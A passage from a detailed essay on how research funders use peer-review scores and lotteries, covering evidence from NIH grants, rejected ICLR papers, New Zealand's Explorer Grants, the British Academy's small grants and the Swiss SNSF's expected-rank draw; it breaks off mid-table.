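All of these studies leave out the applications that the NIH turned down. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that this omission makes the studies invalid as tests of peer review. Both worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the reviews, so they had an interest in the question, but their statistical point is sound. They give the example of a pilot screening test whose scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training. When the school admitted only the top 13% of applicants, the correlation among those admitted was 0.18. The test was as good as before, but a narrower range of scores lowers the correlation, just as it lowers the ICC.

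The standard correction for this effect is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation among all applicants, $r'$ is the correlation among those selected, and $u$ is the spread of scores in the selected group as a fraction of the spread in the whole. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so for the top 20 $u$ is 0.2. The correlation in the reanalysis by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall was about 0.09. The formula implies a correlation of about 0.4 among all applications, which is respectable. But it assumes that the relationship is equally steep at every score, and nobody can check that without funding poor proposals.

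The weak correlation does not prove that reviewers are bad at their job, but it is still the relevant correlation for a band lottery. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall suggest an alternative to a draw within the top 20%, which is to let the agency choose among those applications by its own priorities. That would give the choice back to staff and their preferences.

A more serious problem is that the poorly scored grants in these samples are unusual among poorly scored applications. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded almost all of those in the top 10 percentiles, but only about 3% of those between the 35th and 40th percentiles. About 15% of all awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. Staff picked these because they saw promise in them, then often negotiated changes to the plans. They also cut budgets and durations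 more where scores were worse. If the staff chose well and the changes helped, poorly scored grants would do better than expected from their scores, and the scores would look less useful than they were.

Other funders' data have similar limits. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations at a US biomedical programme, but the programme had funded only 227 of its 2,063 applications.

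Researchers can instead follow the rejected applicants. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, cite earlier work in which the best of the rejected proposals did better than the accepted ones on publication measures. Such comparisons don't separate how well the funder chose from the effect of the money. That effect may be small. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* estimates that an NIH research grant adds about one publication over five years, or 7%, perhaps partly because people who lose one grant find another. But if they do, the comparison also depends on which rejected applicants other funders chose. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores.

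### Grants from below the funding line

In 2009, a stimulus law gave the NIH an extra $10.4 billion to spend within two years. Some of this paid for applications that had passed review but missed the funding line, which allowed their results to be compared with those of grants that had met it. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 grants below the line at the NIH's heart institute with 458 above it from the same year. It weighted each resulting paper's citations by what was normal for its subject, type and year. Median citation impact per million dollars was 2.15 for the grants below the line and 2.03 for those above it (P = 0.61).

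One would expect this result if scores near the line were arbitrary, but it is far from proving that the two groups were equally good. Results varied widely within each group. The middle half of the grants below the line ranged from 0.73 to 4.68. With 165 grants and that much variation, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. The measure also favours small grants if the first dollars are the most productive. The median grant below the line was $1.03 million for three years, while the median grant above it was $1.87 million for almost five. By May 2014, the projects above the line had produced about 8.5 papers per grant, and those below it about six.

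The 165 were also not a random sample of the applications that had missed the line. NHLBI took research grants from between the 15th and 25th percentiles and looked for projects that could make significant advances in two years. The comparison therefore tests a ranking combined with a second selection by staff, just below the line, and cannot show what would happen further down.

In *Project Selection in NIH*, Park, Lee and Kim (2014) studied the same stimulus money across the whole NIH and got a different result. Projects from below the line had 13.8% less impact per dollar than regular projects. The regular projects were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce papers in the most cited 5%, though neither group was more likely to produce nothing. The study included several thousand stimulus projects, enough to detect a difference that 165 grants would probably not reveal. The difference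 almost disappeared after adjusting for attributes that a funder could look up without asking reviewers for scores, such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants. Li and Agha, by contrast, found that scores helped predict results even after accounting for an applicant's record, but they studied a much wider range of scores.

### Rejected papers at a machine-learning conference

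Studying papers avoids some of these difficulties, because a rejected paper already exists and other researchers can cite it. Wang uses submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviews and scores even for papers it rejects. The main sample contains 10,625 rejected submissions from seven years between 2017 and 2024, most of which had three to five reviewers.

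Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have added if it had had room for 10% more papers than it accepted each year, which would have meant another 686. Wang selected that many by each of several rules and compared their later citations with the average result of a lottery among all the rejected papers. The study measured citations after two years as a percentile among papers submitted the same year, with a higher percentile meaning more citations.

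One rule ranked papers by their average score, another by their highest score, and a third by the variance of their scores, a measure of disagreement. A fourth used the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers. It was meant to find papers that a golden ticket might save, where one reviewer was far more enthusiastic than the rest. Under this rule, a paper with scores of 8, 4 and 4 ranks above one with 6, 5 and 5, although their averages are the same.

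| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One reviewer's unusual support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing papers by average score clearly beat the lottery, with a gain of 10.69 points when there was room for only 1% more papers. Choosing them by one reviewer's unusual support did about as well as the lottery. The highest single score did almost as well as the average, but this is weak evidence for following enthusiasts, because papers with a high top score usually have a high average too. After Wang removed the part of the top score explained by the average and the number of reviewers, its advantage disappeared (−1.29 points, with an interval from −3.42 to 1.23).

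A separate check had the same result. Wang paired papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers, but only one paper in each pair had an individual score high enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with known citations, the papers with such a supporter were ahead by 0.17 points (−2.60 to 2.76). A lone supporter seems to add little predictive information beyond the average score.

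Wang counted a rule as doing "about as well as the lottery" if the 90% interval for the difference between them stayed within five points either way. Selecting papers by unusual support met this standard when there was room for 10% more papers, but not when there was room for 5% more. It would have failed a three-point standard at either size. Wang chose the five-point margin after looking at preliminary results. So a modest benefit from lone supporters is still possible.

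Citation records were missing for 30.2% of the rejected papers, mostly from 2022 onwards. Wang tried three assumptions about these papers, including that they all ranked at the bottom for citations. Under these assumptions, the gain from using average scores ranged from 5.05 to 9.88 points, while using unusual support always did slightly worse than the lottery. Without any assumption, the result for unusual support could be anywhere from about 31 points below the lottery to about 30 points above it. The data therefore cannot be used to tell whether lone supporters were right mainly about papers that later became hard to trace.

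Average percentiles would not reveal rare large successes. A percentile stops at 100, so a paper that founds a new line of research counts for barely more than one that does very well. Advocates of golden tickets care most about papers of the first kind, and a selection rule could yield more of them without raising the average percentile.

The study's figure of 6.63 points probably overstates what a funder would lose through a partial lottery, for two reasons. Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including weak ones, while a funder would draw only from proposals that had passed review. ICLR reviewers were also judging finished work rather than proposals. Separately, the people who review machine-learning papers belong to much the same community as those who cite them. If they share a preference for some kinds of work, average scores will predict citations partly for that reason.

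### The case for individual discretion

Some reformers blame averaging itself. A proposal that everyone finds acceptable can beat one that a single reviewer thinks brilliant and the others find odd. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) suggests that agencies may be cautious partly because they rely on a simple average of reviews. Wang cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that grant peer review was at best a weak predictor of performance, and that its clearest effect was a bias against innovative work. Reviewers would also have plenty of proposals on which to use a golden ticket. In part of a Swiss call, at least one reviewer had voted above the funding line for 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals.

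Some evidence favours letting individuals decide. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentiles worse than 50, so program officers had almost certainly made exceptions for them. These grants earned more citations than their scores predicted, which suggests that the officers had spotted something the committees had missed. But officers made such exceptions very rarely, and they could ask for changes before paying. An officer may choose much better when picking one exceptional case a year than when picking every grant.

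ARPA-E gives individuals much more freedom. Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney found that its directors' preference for proposals that divide reviewers did not significantly reduce short-term project performance. This is encouraging, because directors who favor controversial projects and have poor judgment should produce more failures. But short-term performance is a weak guide to whether an agency produces unusual technologies. The study also did not compare the directors' choices with the projects that would have been chosen by average score or by lottery for the same money.

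The Villum Experiment, a programme of the Danish foundation Villum Fonden, comes closest to a pure golden ticket. Since 2017, each reviewer has had a decisive vote that guarantees funding for one proposal per round. In the published study of this vote, Bloch and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed grantees about how they saw risk. They did not measure whether projects funded only because of one reviewer's vote turned out better than others. The foundation could find out by comparing these projects with the rejected proposals that had the highest average scores, though it would need to know the outcomes of both groups.

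The US National Science Foundation has moved more slowly. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and in September of that year the foundation announced a partnership with IFP to test new review methods, but did not name the methods. The foundation's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes golden-ticket trials, and in September 2026 it announced an Office of Metascience. Wang, writing that month, still describes the trials as a proposal and notes that the proposal includes no evaluation of outcomes. Fiscal year 2027 began only on 1 October 2026, so the proposed trials cannot have produced results yet.

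Real tickets could work better than the rule Wang tested. An ICLR reviewer can give high scores to any number of papers, and some of the unusually high scores in the data probably came from lenient reviewers with no special enthusiasm. Wang could not correct for this because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for every paper. A reviewer with a single ticket has to choose one proposal, so her general leniency no longer matters. She can also use knowledge that a score does not express, such as how the applicant handled a setback in earlier work. But she may use the ticket to favor a friend or her own specialty, which she has less opportunity to do with a conference score.

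### Averages, single judges and lotteries

A golden ticket is an exception within a panel, but a grantmaker who decides alone ranks everything herself. None of these studies compares a ranking of that kind with an average and a lottery. It is possible to make a rough estimate from the reliability figures, however. Suppose that the part of a reviewer's score that nobody else shares predicts nothing. Her correlation with the outcome, $r_1$, then depends on the correlation for an average of $k$ reviewers, $r_k$:

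$$r_1 = r_k\sqrt{\frac{\text{ICC}_1}{\text{ICC}_k}}$$

If reliability is 0.3 for one reviewer and 0.63 for the average of four, a single reviewer's scores would have 69% of the average's predictive power. One person ranking all of Wang's rejected papers would therefore gain about 4.6 points over a lottery, compared with 6.6 for the average.

So a grantmaker working alone should beat chance in a pool of mixed quality, though by less than several people would together. Her advantage comes from judgments that other competent people would share. Where her taste leads her to disagree with them, Wang's results give no evidence that she does better than a lottery. In the invented fund with 42 sound proposals and 12 grants, two competent grantmakers differed only in their preferences, so replacing one grantmaker's preferences with a draw would not clearly lower average citations.

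Real middle groups will still contain some differences in quality visible to reviewers. A gain of 6.63 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 between average scores and later citation percentiles. With that correlation, giving the 12 grants to the proposals with the best average scores would raise the average outcome of the funded proposals by about four percentile points compared with a draw. Using one grantmaker's ranking would raise it by a little under three. Both figures are probably too high, because proposals in a middle group are more alike than Wang's rejected papers were.

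Li and Agha provide the most direct evidence for a funder that cares mainly about rare large successes. Grants with percentile scores near 0, the best possible, produced more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near 10, and the difference was about as large as the total number of such papers from an average grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, scores made almost no difference to the number of these papers. The scores were averaged across large committees, and the results cover only grants that the NIH funded. For such a funder, the results still favour a band lottery over a threshold lottery, because a band lottery funds the few highest-rated proposals without a draw.

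## Draws among all proposals above a threshold: New Zealand and the British Academy

New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy both choose at random among all proposals that pass review, so an outstanding proposal has no better chance than one that barely passed. Both schemes fund small projects, so less is lost when an outstanding proposal is not drawn than would be lost at a funder of large programmes.

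### The Explorer Grant from 2013 to 2019

The Health Research Council is New Zealand's main government funder of health research. In 2013 it began drawing lots for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 over up to two years and make up about 2% of its spending. The grants fund ideas too new to have the supporting data that the Council's ordinary schemes require. The Council thought it might be difficult, or even inappropriate, to score and compare risky ideas whose results were unpredictable.

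*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme worked in its first seven years. Applicants wrote six pages without naming anyone on the team. Each application went to one of four three-member panels: two biomedical, one clinical and one for public health. The Council asked panel members to step aside if they thought they recognised an applicant, which can easily happen in a small country.

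The members voted yes or no on whether the idea was potentially transformative and whether it was viable. A transformative idea had to be more than the next step in current research, with the potential to radically change existing knowledge or open up a new field. Two yes votes put an application into the pool. The Council then used Microsoft Excel to give each application a random number and funded them in ascending order until the money ran out. Unsuccessful applicants learned whether they had failed at the panel or in the draw, and could apply again in either case.

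| Year | Applications | Passed the panel | Funded | Chance of funding after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 | 65% |

The panels decided the outcome for most applicants. They rejected 308 of the 394 applications, and only 30 more lost in the draw. In 2016 and 2018 the budget covered every application that passed the panel, so chance did not affect the results. After the first year, 77% of the applications that reached the draw won a grant.

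Two votes out of three are a weak basis for that decision. If a single Explorer reviewer has a reliability of 0.3, which is typical of reviewers at other funders, two panels of three that each passed the best 22% of applications by average score would agree on only about half of their choices. Yes-or-no votes contain less information than scores, so the real figure could be lower. Deciding whether an idea is transformative also resembles judging a proposal's significance, and reviewers in the experiment that Forscher and colleagues analysed agreed even less on significance than on the overall score.

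A reviewer who failed sound proposals to help her favourites could make them certain to win by passing only as many proposals as the money would cover. There would then be no effective draw, as happened in some years. Liu and colleagues do not suggest that anyone arranged this, and it would have been hard to do across four panels whose members each had one vote. A grantmaker who set and applied the threshold alone could do it easily.

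### The 2026 round

The Council still used the draw in 2026. Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), the Council puts all fundable applications in random order and offers grants in that order until the budget runs out. As before, grants are worth up to NZ$150,000, applications are anonymous, and three reviewers check whether each one meets the criteria but do not score it.

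An application must now also be likely to advance Māori health, which brings the number of criteria to three. Each added criterion gives a reviewer another reason to vote no. If a reviewer passed 80% of applications on each criterion, and the criteria were unrelated, the reviewer would approve 64% of applications under two criteria and 51% under three.

Whether an application passes can also depend on how votes are counted. The guidelines require a majority of reviewers to agree that all the criteria are met. Suppose one reviewer doubts only that an idea is transformative, another doubts only that it is viable, and the third has no doubts. Each criterion has at least two votes in its favour, but only one reviewer thinks the application meets all three, so it would apparently fail.

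A bigger change is that reviewers no longer meet. In previous years, an application entered the pool automatically if all three reviewers approved it in separate online votes. Some of the others went to an online committee meeting, where a majority could still admit them. In 2026, an application entered the pool if at least two of the three reviewers approved it in their separate votes. The Council probably lost little accuracy by ending the meetings, given the Finnish and NIH evidence on panel discussion, and one forceful member can no longer win over the rest. However, applicants no longer receive feedback from the committee.

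Other people gained discretion in the same round, because the Council now withdraws applications that are out of scope. Basic research on biological mechanisms and social research on the causes of ill health are in scope only if they show a pathway to better health or a better health system. Someone has to decide whether that pathway is convincing, and the draw cannot correct a wrong decision.

The scope was still broad enough for very different projects to win. The University of Otago received eight grants, including ones for a sprayable mussel-oil gel to treat mouth ulcers and a study of how economic policy affects health. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven winners, including a plan for pharmacists to provide HIV-prevention drugs. These two universities alone won as many grants as the whole country did in 2019.

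The Council's governing board makes the final decision, and its role is harder to reconcile with a lottery. Under the guidelines, all fundable applications are equally likely to receive money, but the board will also consider government priorities and the balance of its portfolio, and its decisions will align with current priorities "to the greatest extent possible". The board can meet both commitments only if it applies its priorities before the draw and then accepts the drawn order. If it skips a winner that fits the priorities poorly, the draw is only advisory. Publishing the random order alongside the awards would reveal any skipped winners, which a list of grants alone would not.

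### What happens when the Council closes

New Zealand's government plans to abolish the Council. The Cabinet paper *Transitioning health research funding from the Health Research Council* (2026), released by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), proposes moving health research funding to Research Funding New Zealand in 2028. This new board will make most of the government's research funding decisions. The Council would close at the same time and would continue to allocate its funds until then. The ministers behind the plan want a simpler system that applies the same national priorities to health research as to other science.

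To abolish the Council, Parliament must repeal its founding Act of 1990. *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026) reports that an election on 7 November 2026 left the ruling coalition one seat short of a majority. A caretaker government cannot make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency, so any part of the plan that still needs a new law or a major decision will have to wait.

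It is unclear whether the Explorer Grant will continue. According to MBIE's *A new funding strategy for the science system* (May 2026), there was no plan to suspend the Council's funding rounds, but that decision was up to the Council. In October the government published five-year investment plans that took effect immediately. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Government releases Pillar Investment Plans to guide science investment* (2026) stated that the Council was still working out how to align its current and future rounds with the plans.

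By early December, the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Ideas funding* page listed 2027 rounds for larger projects and programmes, but none for Explorer Grants. The previous Explorer round had opened on 20 November 2025, so the next one was either late or not coming. MBIE's *Research Funding New Zealand* says that assessors, panels and experts will inform the new board's decisions, and does not mention a lottery. Even if the board keeps the draw, stricter priorities could reduce the kinds of research that enter it.

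### The British Academy's Small Research Grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began a similar trial in 2022 with its Small Research Grants, which pay up to £10,000 towards the expenses of a project lasting up to two years. Fellows of the Academy first check whether each application meets a quality threshold, much as they do for its other awards. The Academy then draws the winners from the applications that pass.

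This threshold is far easier to pass than the one in New Zealand. British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) puts the share that passed at around 60% in every round. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If the usual 60% passed, the chance of an application that entered the draw was

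$$\frac{0.19}{0.60} \approx 0.32$$

or about one in three. The real odds may have differed between subjects, because several smaller partners help to pay for the grants and some of them may support only their own discipline.

When the threshold is lenient, the choice of reviewers has less effect on which applicants enter the draw. If the Academy's reviewers were as reliable as the hypothetical Explorer panel, with an average score reliability of 0.56, about three quarters of the applications that passed would pass again with different reviewers, compared with half in New Zealand.

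But a draw doesn't determine where the threshold should be, so people still decide how lenient to make it. If the Fellows had passed 40% of the applications, an application's chance in the draw would have risen from 32% to 48%, and the reviewers would have excluded another fifth of the applicants.

The Academy hoped that the draw would reduce its assessors' work. Anna Vignoles, director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says that it has. But the number of applicants has risen by about 70%, so the assessors' total workload has fallen only if they spend over 41% less time on each application. The announcement includes no figures for their hours. Most of the extra applications win nothing, so applicants also spend more time in total on unsuccessful applications.

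In 2025 the Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants can last two years and a three-year trial left too little time to study the results of the research. The Academy had also begun to draw lots for seed funding in its network for early-career researchers. Neither scheme has yet produced evidence on whether the projects chosen by lot are better or worse than those the Academy would have chosen by ranking.

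### Who applied and who won

The Academy gives greater diversity as a primary reason for continuing. After it introduced the draw, the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. Had they still won awards at their old rate relative to their share of applications, they would now have

$$19\% \times \frac{11}{13} \approx 16\%$$

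of the awards. So about five of the six extra percentage points came from who applied. The Academy rounds its figures to whole points, which could easily account for the sixth.

The remaining gap between Asian applicants' share of applications (19%) and their share of awards (17%) must come from the luck of the draws or from the threshold, because a fair draw does not favour anyone. If it all came from the threshold, about 54% of Asian applicants would have passed, compared with about 61% of everyone else. A lower pass rate could reflect bias, differences in the proposals or both. The Academy could narrow down the cause by publishing the pass rate for each group.

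Its other figures are harder to interpret. Black and Black British researchers' share of applications rose from 3% to 4%, and their share of awards rose from 2% to 3%, but these changes are too small to analyse when the figures are rounded. The share of awards going to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%. If the Academy had made 1,000 awards before the change and 1,000 after it, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to three points.

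The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports that applicants from Black, Asian and other ethnic minority backgrounds won more than 27% of awards, up from 18% the previous year. The Academy warned that later rounds might turn out differently because of the randomisation.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what would have happened without the draw. The Academy could have recorded the same figures if British universities were already hiring more researchers from Asia, if they were cutting their own small grants and sending staff to look elsewhere, or if publicity around the trial attracted people who had never heard of the scheme.

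Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, a conference paper, deal with part of this problem. They compare the small grants with two Academy fellowships that did not switch to a draw, and estimate the effect of the switch as

$$(S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}})$$

where $S$ is a figure for the small grants, such as the share of Asian applicants, and $F$ is the same figure for the fellowships. If that share had risen by six points in the small grants and four in the fellowships, this method would credit the switch with two.

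Researchers found that the British Academy received about 500 additional applicants a year under the new procedure. Numbers grew in every demographic group, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. They also grew both at the large research universities of the Russell Group and at other universities. This is better evidence that the procedure attracted people than anything in the Academy's own announcements.

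It still depends on the assumption that applications for small grants and fellowships would have changed in parallel without the draw. Fellowships are for people at particular career stages, so a change in university hiring could affect applications for them differently. Any effect of publicity for the trial would also count as an effect of the draw. The evaluators are also not outsiders, since Emond works at the Academy and Barnett co-wrote Liu and colleagues' paper, which recommends wider use of such lotteries.

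Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of applicants could also broaden the range of ideas, but they analysed applicants' characteristics and universities, which cannot confirm this. A historian from an underrepresented group may propose the same kind of archival project as other historians. To find out whether a draw reduces the influence of reviewers' preferences for certain kinds of research, the Academy would have to classify proposals by topic and method and compare those submitted, those that passed the threshold and those that were funded.

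The Volkswagen Foundation's figures concern awards more directly, because its draw came after a jury had picked its favourites. Before 2017, women submitted one in six of the approved proposals. The foundation reports that with the draw, women submitted one in four of the approved proposals, in line with their overall participation.

The draw probably did not cause the whole increase, because it supplied at most half of the awards. If women still made up one-sixth of the jury's own picks, they would have needed about one-third of the awards made by draw to reach a quarter of the total. That could have happened if women had submitted an unusually large share of the sound proposals that the jury passed over. Otherwise, the jury must also have picked more women, or chance must have raised their share in rounds with only a few dozen awards each.

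### A draw before anyone reads the proposals

Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education draws lots before reviewers see any applications. Its staff checked short expressions of interest only for eligibility, and the draw selected 500 of 5,792 applicants to submit full proposals. Each applicant had a 9% chance of reaching review. A third of those who submitted a full proposal won a grant.

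Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* reports that the change boosted women's chance of success by almost a quarter. The draw cannot have done this directly, because on average the share of women among the proposals drawn is the same as among all applicants. Some of the improvement could come from the reviewers, from which of the 500 wrote a full proposal, or from chance. Women made up 45% of applicants, and their share in a single draw of 500 could easily be four percentage points higher or lower.

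The evaluation by Luebber and colleagues is also weaker because their Lübeck group had already argued for the approach in *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first*. Their estimate that the approach costs 68% less than conventional review is more plausible than the effect on women, because the saving follows from the design. The foundation received about three full proposals per grant, compared with about seven applications per award for the Explorer Grant in its first seven years and about five for the British Academy in its latest round.

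These schemes leave very different decisions to reviewers.

| Scheme | Chance of winning the draw | Share of unsuccessful applications that reviewers turned down | What reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grant, 2013–19 | 65% | 91% | Who enters the draw |
| British Academy, 2025–26 | About 32% | About 49% | Who enters the draw |
| German draw before review, 2024 | 9% | About 5% | Every award among those drawn |

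German reviewers chose every winner from the proposals they read, as in an ordinary round, although the third column makes them look almost powerless. The early draw does prevent a biased preselection, since staff have little to judge beyond eligibility. The British Academy's late draw and lenient threshold do more to limit the influence of the final decision-makers' tastes.

The early draw in Germany also eliminates more good proposals. Out of 100 outstanding ones, about 91 would be lost before anyone had read them. If all 100 passed the threshold, about 68 would lose in the British Academy's draw, and about 35 would have lost in New Zealand's. A funder that depends on a few exceptional projects would find any of these losses hard to accept, especially the German one. An early draw makes most sense where thousands of people apply and reviewing all their proposals would cost more than many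 of the grants are worth.

### What applicants think

For a Health Research Council survey, Liu and colleagues invited 325 people who had applied for Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% considered the draw acceptable for Explorer Grants, 25% did not, and the rest were unsure. Fewer supported using a draw for other types of grant, with 40% in favour and 37% against.

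Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who knew their results, 78% of winners found the draw acceptable, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Only five people who had lost in the draw itself replied. Three found it acceptable, and none wanted it extended to other grants. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their opinions matter most, because a threshold lottery creates a group of applicants who lose only by chance.

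Winners were also more likely to reply. In the earlier rounds, 61% of them did, compared with 24% of those the panel had rejected. If those who didn't reply felt the same as those who replied with the same result, about 50% of all applicants from those years accepted the draw, rather than the 55% in the responses.

Liu and colleagues surveyed the 2019 applicants before announcing the results, so the outcome could not have influenced their answers. Subtracting the earlier rounds from the totals shows that 37 of these 50 applicants (74%) accepted the draw. Half of them would have accepted it for other grants. Their response rate was much higher, at 68%. This is the survey's most favourable evidence for lotteries, though people who had just chosen to enter one are more likely to approve of them than researchers in general.

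The draw saved applicants little work. Three quarters of respondents spent as much time on their application as they would have without a draw, and 16% spent less. Several said they still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. At the median estimate of 10 days per application, the 394 applications for 56 grants took roughly 70 days of writing per grant. A threshold lottery therefore leaves applicants with most of the work of competing, unless the funder also shortens the form or holds the draw first.

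In the German scheme, applicants had to write only a short statement before the draw. Luebber and colleagues report high satisfaction, but even in this scheme only around half of the applicants preferred a lottery followed by review to the conventional approach.

At the University of Leeds, Davies and Ingram asked applicants, reviewers and moderators about the draw for internal grants. Participants' accounts suggest that the draw modestly improved efficiency and reduced bias, or at least the perception of bias. But participants also worried that it was unfair, blunt and a threat to quality. Davies and Ingram recommend telling people how much chance already affects ordinary peer review. They also advise funders to consider individual applicants as well as groups, since a procedure that is fairer to a group on average may be little comfort to the person who loses.

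When asked about using lotteries more widely, ten New Zealand respondents independently proposed a different remedy, something close to the Swiss band lottery, in which the stand-out applications would win without a draw. Several respondents accepted the draw only if the applications in it were of equal merit, and one asked why the Council did not simply rank them. Applicants were much more comfortable with anonymity, which 89% supported, than with the draw.

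## The Swiss draw near the funding line and the mathematics behind it

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, runs a band lottery similar to the one those ten New Zealand applicants wanted. It uses the lottery for its largest scheme as well as small ones.

### From a pilot to an option in every scheme

The SNSF first tried the draw in Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that lets recent doctoral graduates spend up to two years in a research group abroad. The SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* dates the pilot to 2018–2020. Two panel members scored each application from 1 to 6. Clearly outstanding applications won funding at this stage and clearly weak ones were rejected. The panel then met to discuss and rank the rest. If it could not separate the applications around the funding line, it could draw lots.

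In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, Trentacosti (2021) interviewed Marco Bieri, who worked on the pilot. Bieri said that panels had sometimes had to choose between proposals that the official criteria could not separate, and that irrelevant considerations could then affect the choice. Applicants mostly asked technical questions about the draw. Panel members were more doubtful at first, and some worried about the SNSF's reputation, but their trust grew with experience.

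In 2021 the SNSF allowed draws in all its schemes. Staff write each proposal's number on a piece of paper and seal it in an opaque capsule. Someone then takes the capsules from a clear bowl one at a time, on film. The SNSF follows this procedure because Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible. The SNSF also tells applicants if a draw decided their case.

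The SNSF decides few applications by lot. In the first draw in Project Funding, its main scheme, it decided 9 of 278 proposals in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering (3%) this way. *An almost fair system under stress*, an undated article in the magazine Horizons published after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, reports that 4.5% of project applications had been decided by lot by the time of writing. The SNSF's current description of its procedure gives no newer figure.

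Competition has since increased. SNSF's *An investment for the economy and society* reports that 30% of Project Funding proposals succeeded in 2025, down from 36% in 2024. The scheme received a record 1,451 applications in October 2025, according to SNSF (2025). More good proposals now miss the funding line, but the draws won't necessarily get larger, because their size depends on how many proposals are close to the line.

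The draw is still optional. Under SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, a committee of the foundation's Research Council sets the funding line after a panel has scored the proposals. If the line runs through a group of proposals of equal quality, the committee may draw lots or fund none of them. The panel members who scored the proposals therefore do not decide where chance applies. But a committee that disliked the proposals in a tied group could still reject them all.

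### From scores to expected ranks

Someone has to decide which proposals are too close to separate. Average scores are a poor guide, because neighbouring averages often differ by less than the reviewers' errors. Heyard and colleagues cite a calculation that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers per proposal to detect small differences reliably. Averages also depend on who votes. Panel members don't vote on proposals where they have a conflict of interest, so an applicant can gain when a harsh member can't vote.

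Heyard and colleagues developed a statistical ranking to deal with both problems. *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking*, by Heyard, Ott and colleagues, reports that the Research Council decided to adopt it for most schemes later in 2022. Egger, the Council's president, co-invented the method, and several of the other inventors worked at the SNSF.

The model splits the score $y_{ij}$ that panel member $j$ gives proposal $i$ into four parts:

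$$y_{ij} = \bar{y} + \theta_i + \lambda_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores and $\theta_i$ is how far the proposal's quality lies above or below the average. The term $\lambda_{ij}$ is the member's own contribution to the score. It varies from proposal to proposal around $\nu_j$, the member's general leniency, which is negative for a strict member and positive for a generous one. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is error. Heyard and colleagues assume all these quantities follow normal distributions.

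Nobody can observe $\theta_i$ directly. A Bayesian analysis begins with a wide range of possible values for it and uses the scores to narrow that range. In practice, a computer generates thousands of sets of qualities, each of them plausible given the scores. Ranking the proposals in every set shows how often each proposal comes first, second, third and so on. The average of a proposal's ranks is its expected rank:

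$$\text{ER}_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} P(\theta_k \geq \theta_i)$$

A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of each competitor's probability of being at least as good. A proposal that is certain to beat every competitor has an expected rank of 1. If it has an even chance against one competitor and is certain to beat the rest, its expected rank is 1.5.

The spread of a proposal's ranks shows how sure the funder can be about its place. The SNSF method uses a 50% credible interval, which contains the middle half of the distribution. The funder sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget would cover. It accepts proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. It then draws lots for the remaining places among the proposals whose interval crosses the line.

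Heyard and colleagues tested the ranking on 500 simulated panels for which they knew the true order of the proposals. Each panel had ten members and 50 proposals, with some votes missing. The typical error was about 2.1 places with simple averages and 1.9 with expected ranks. This is a small gain, and the simulation did not test whether the draws included the right proposals.

### An example with six proposals

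Suppose a funder has money for three of six proposals, and the computer has calculated these chances of each proposal holding each rank. The numbers are invented.

| Proposal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Expected rank | 50% interval | Result |
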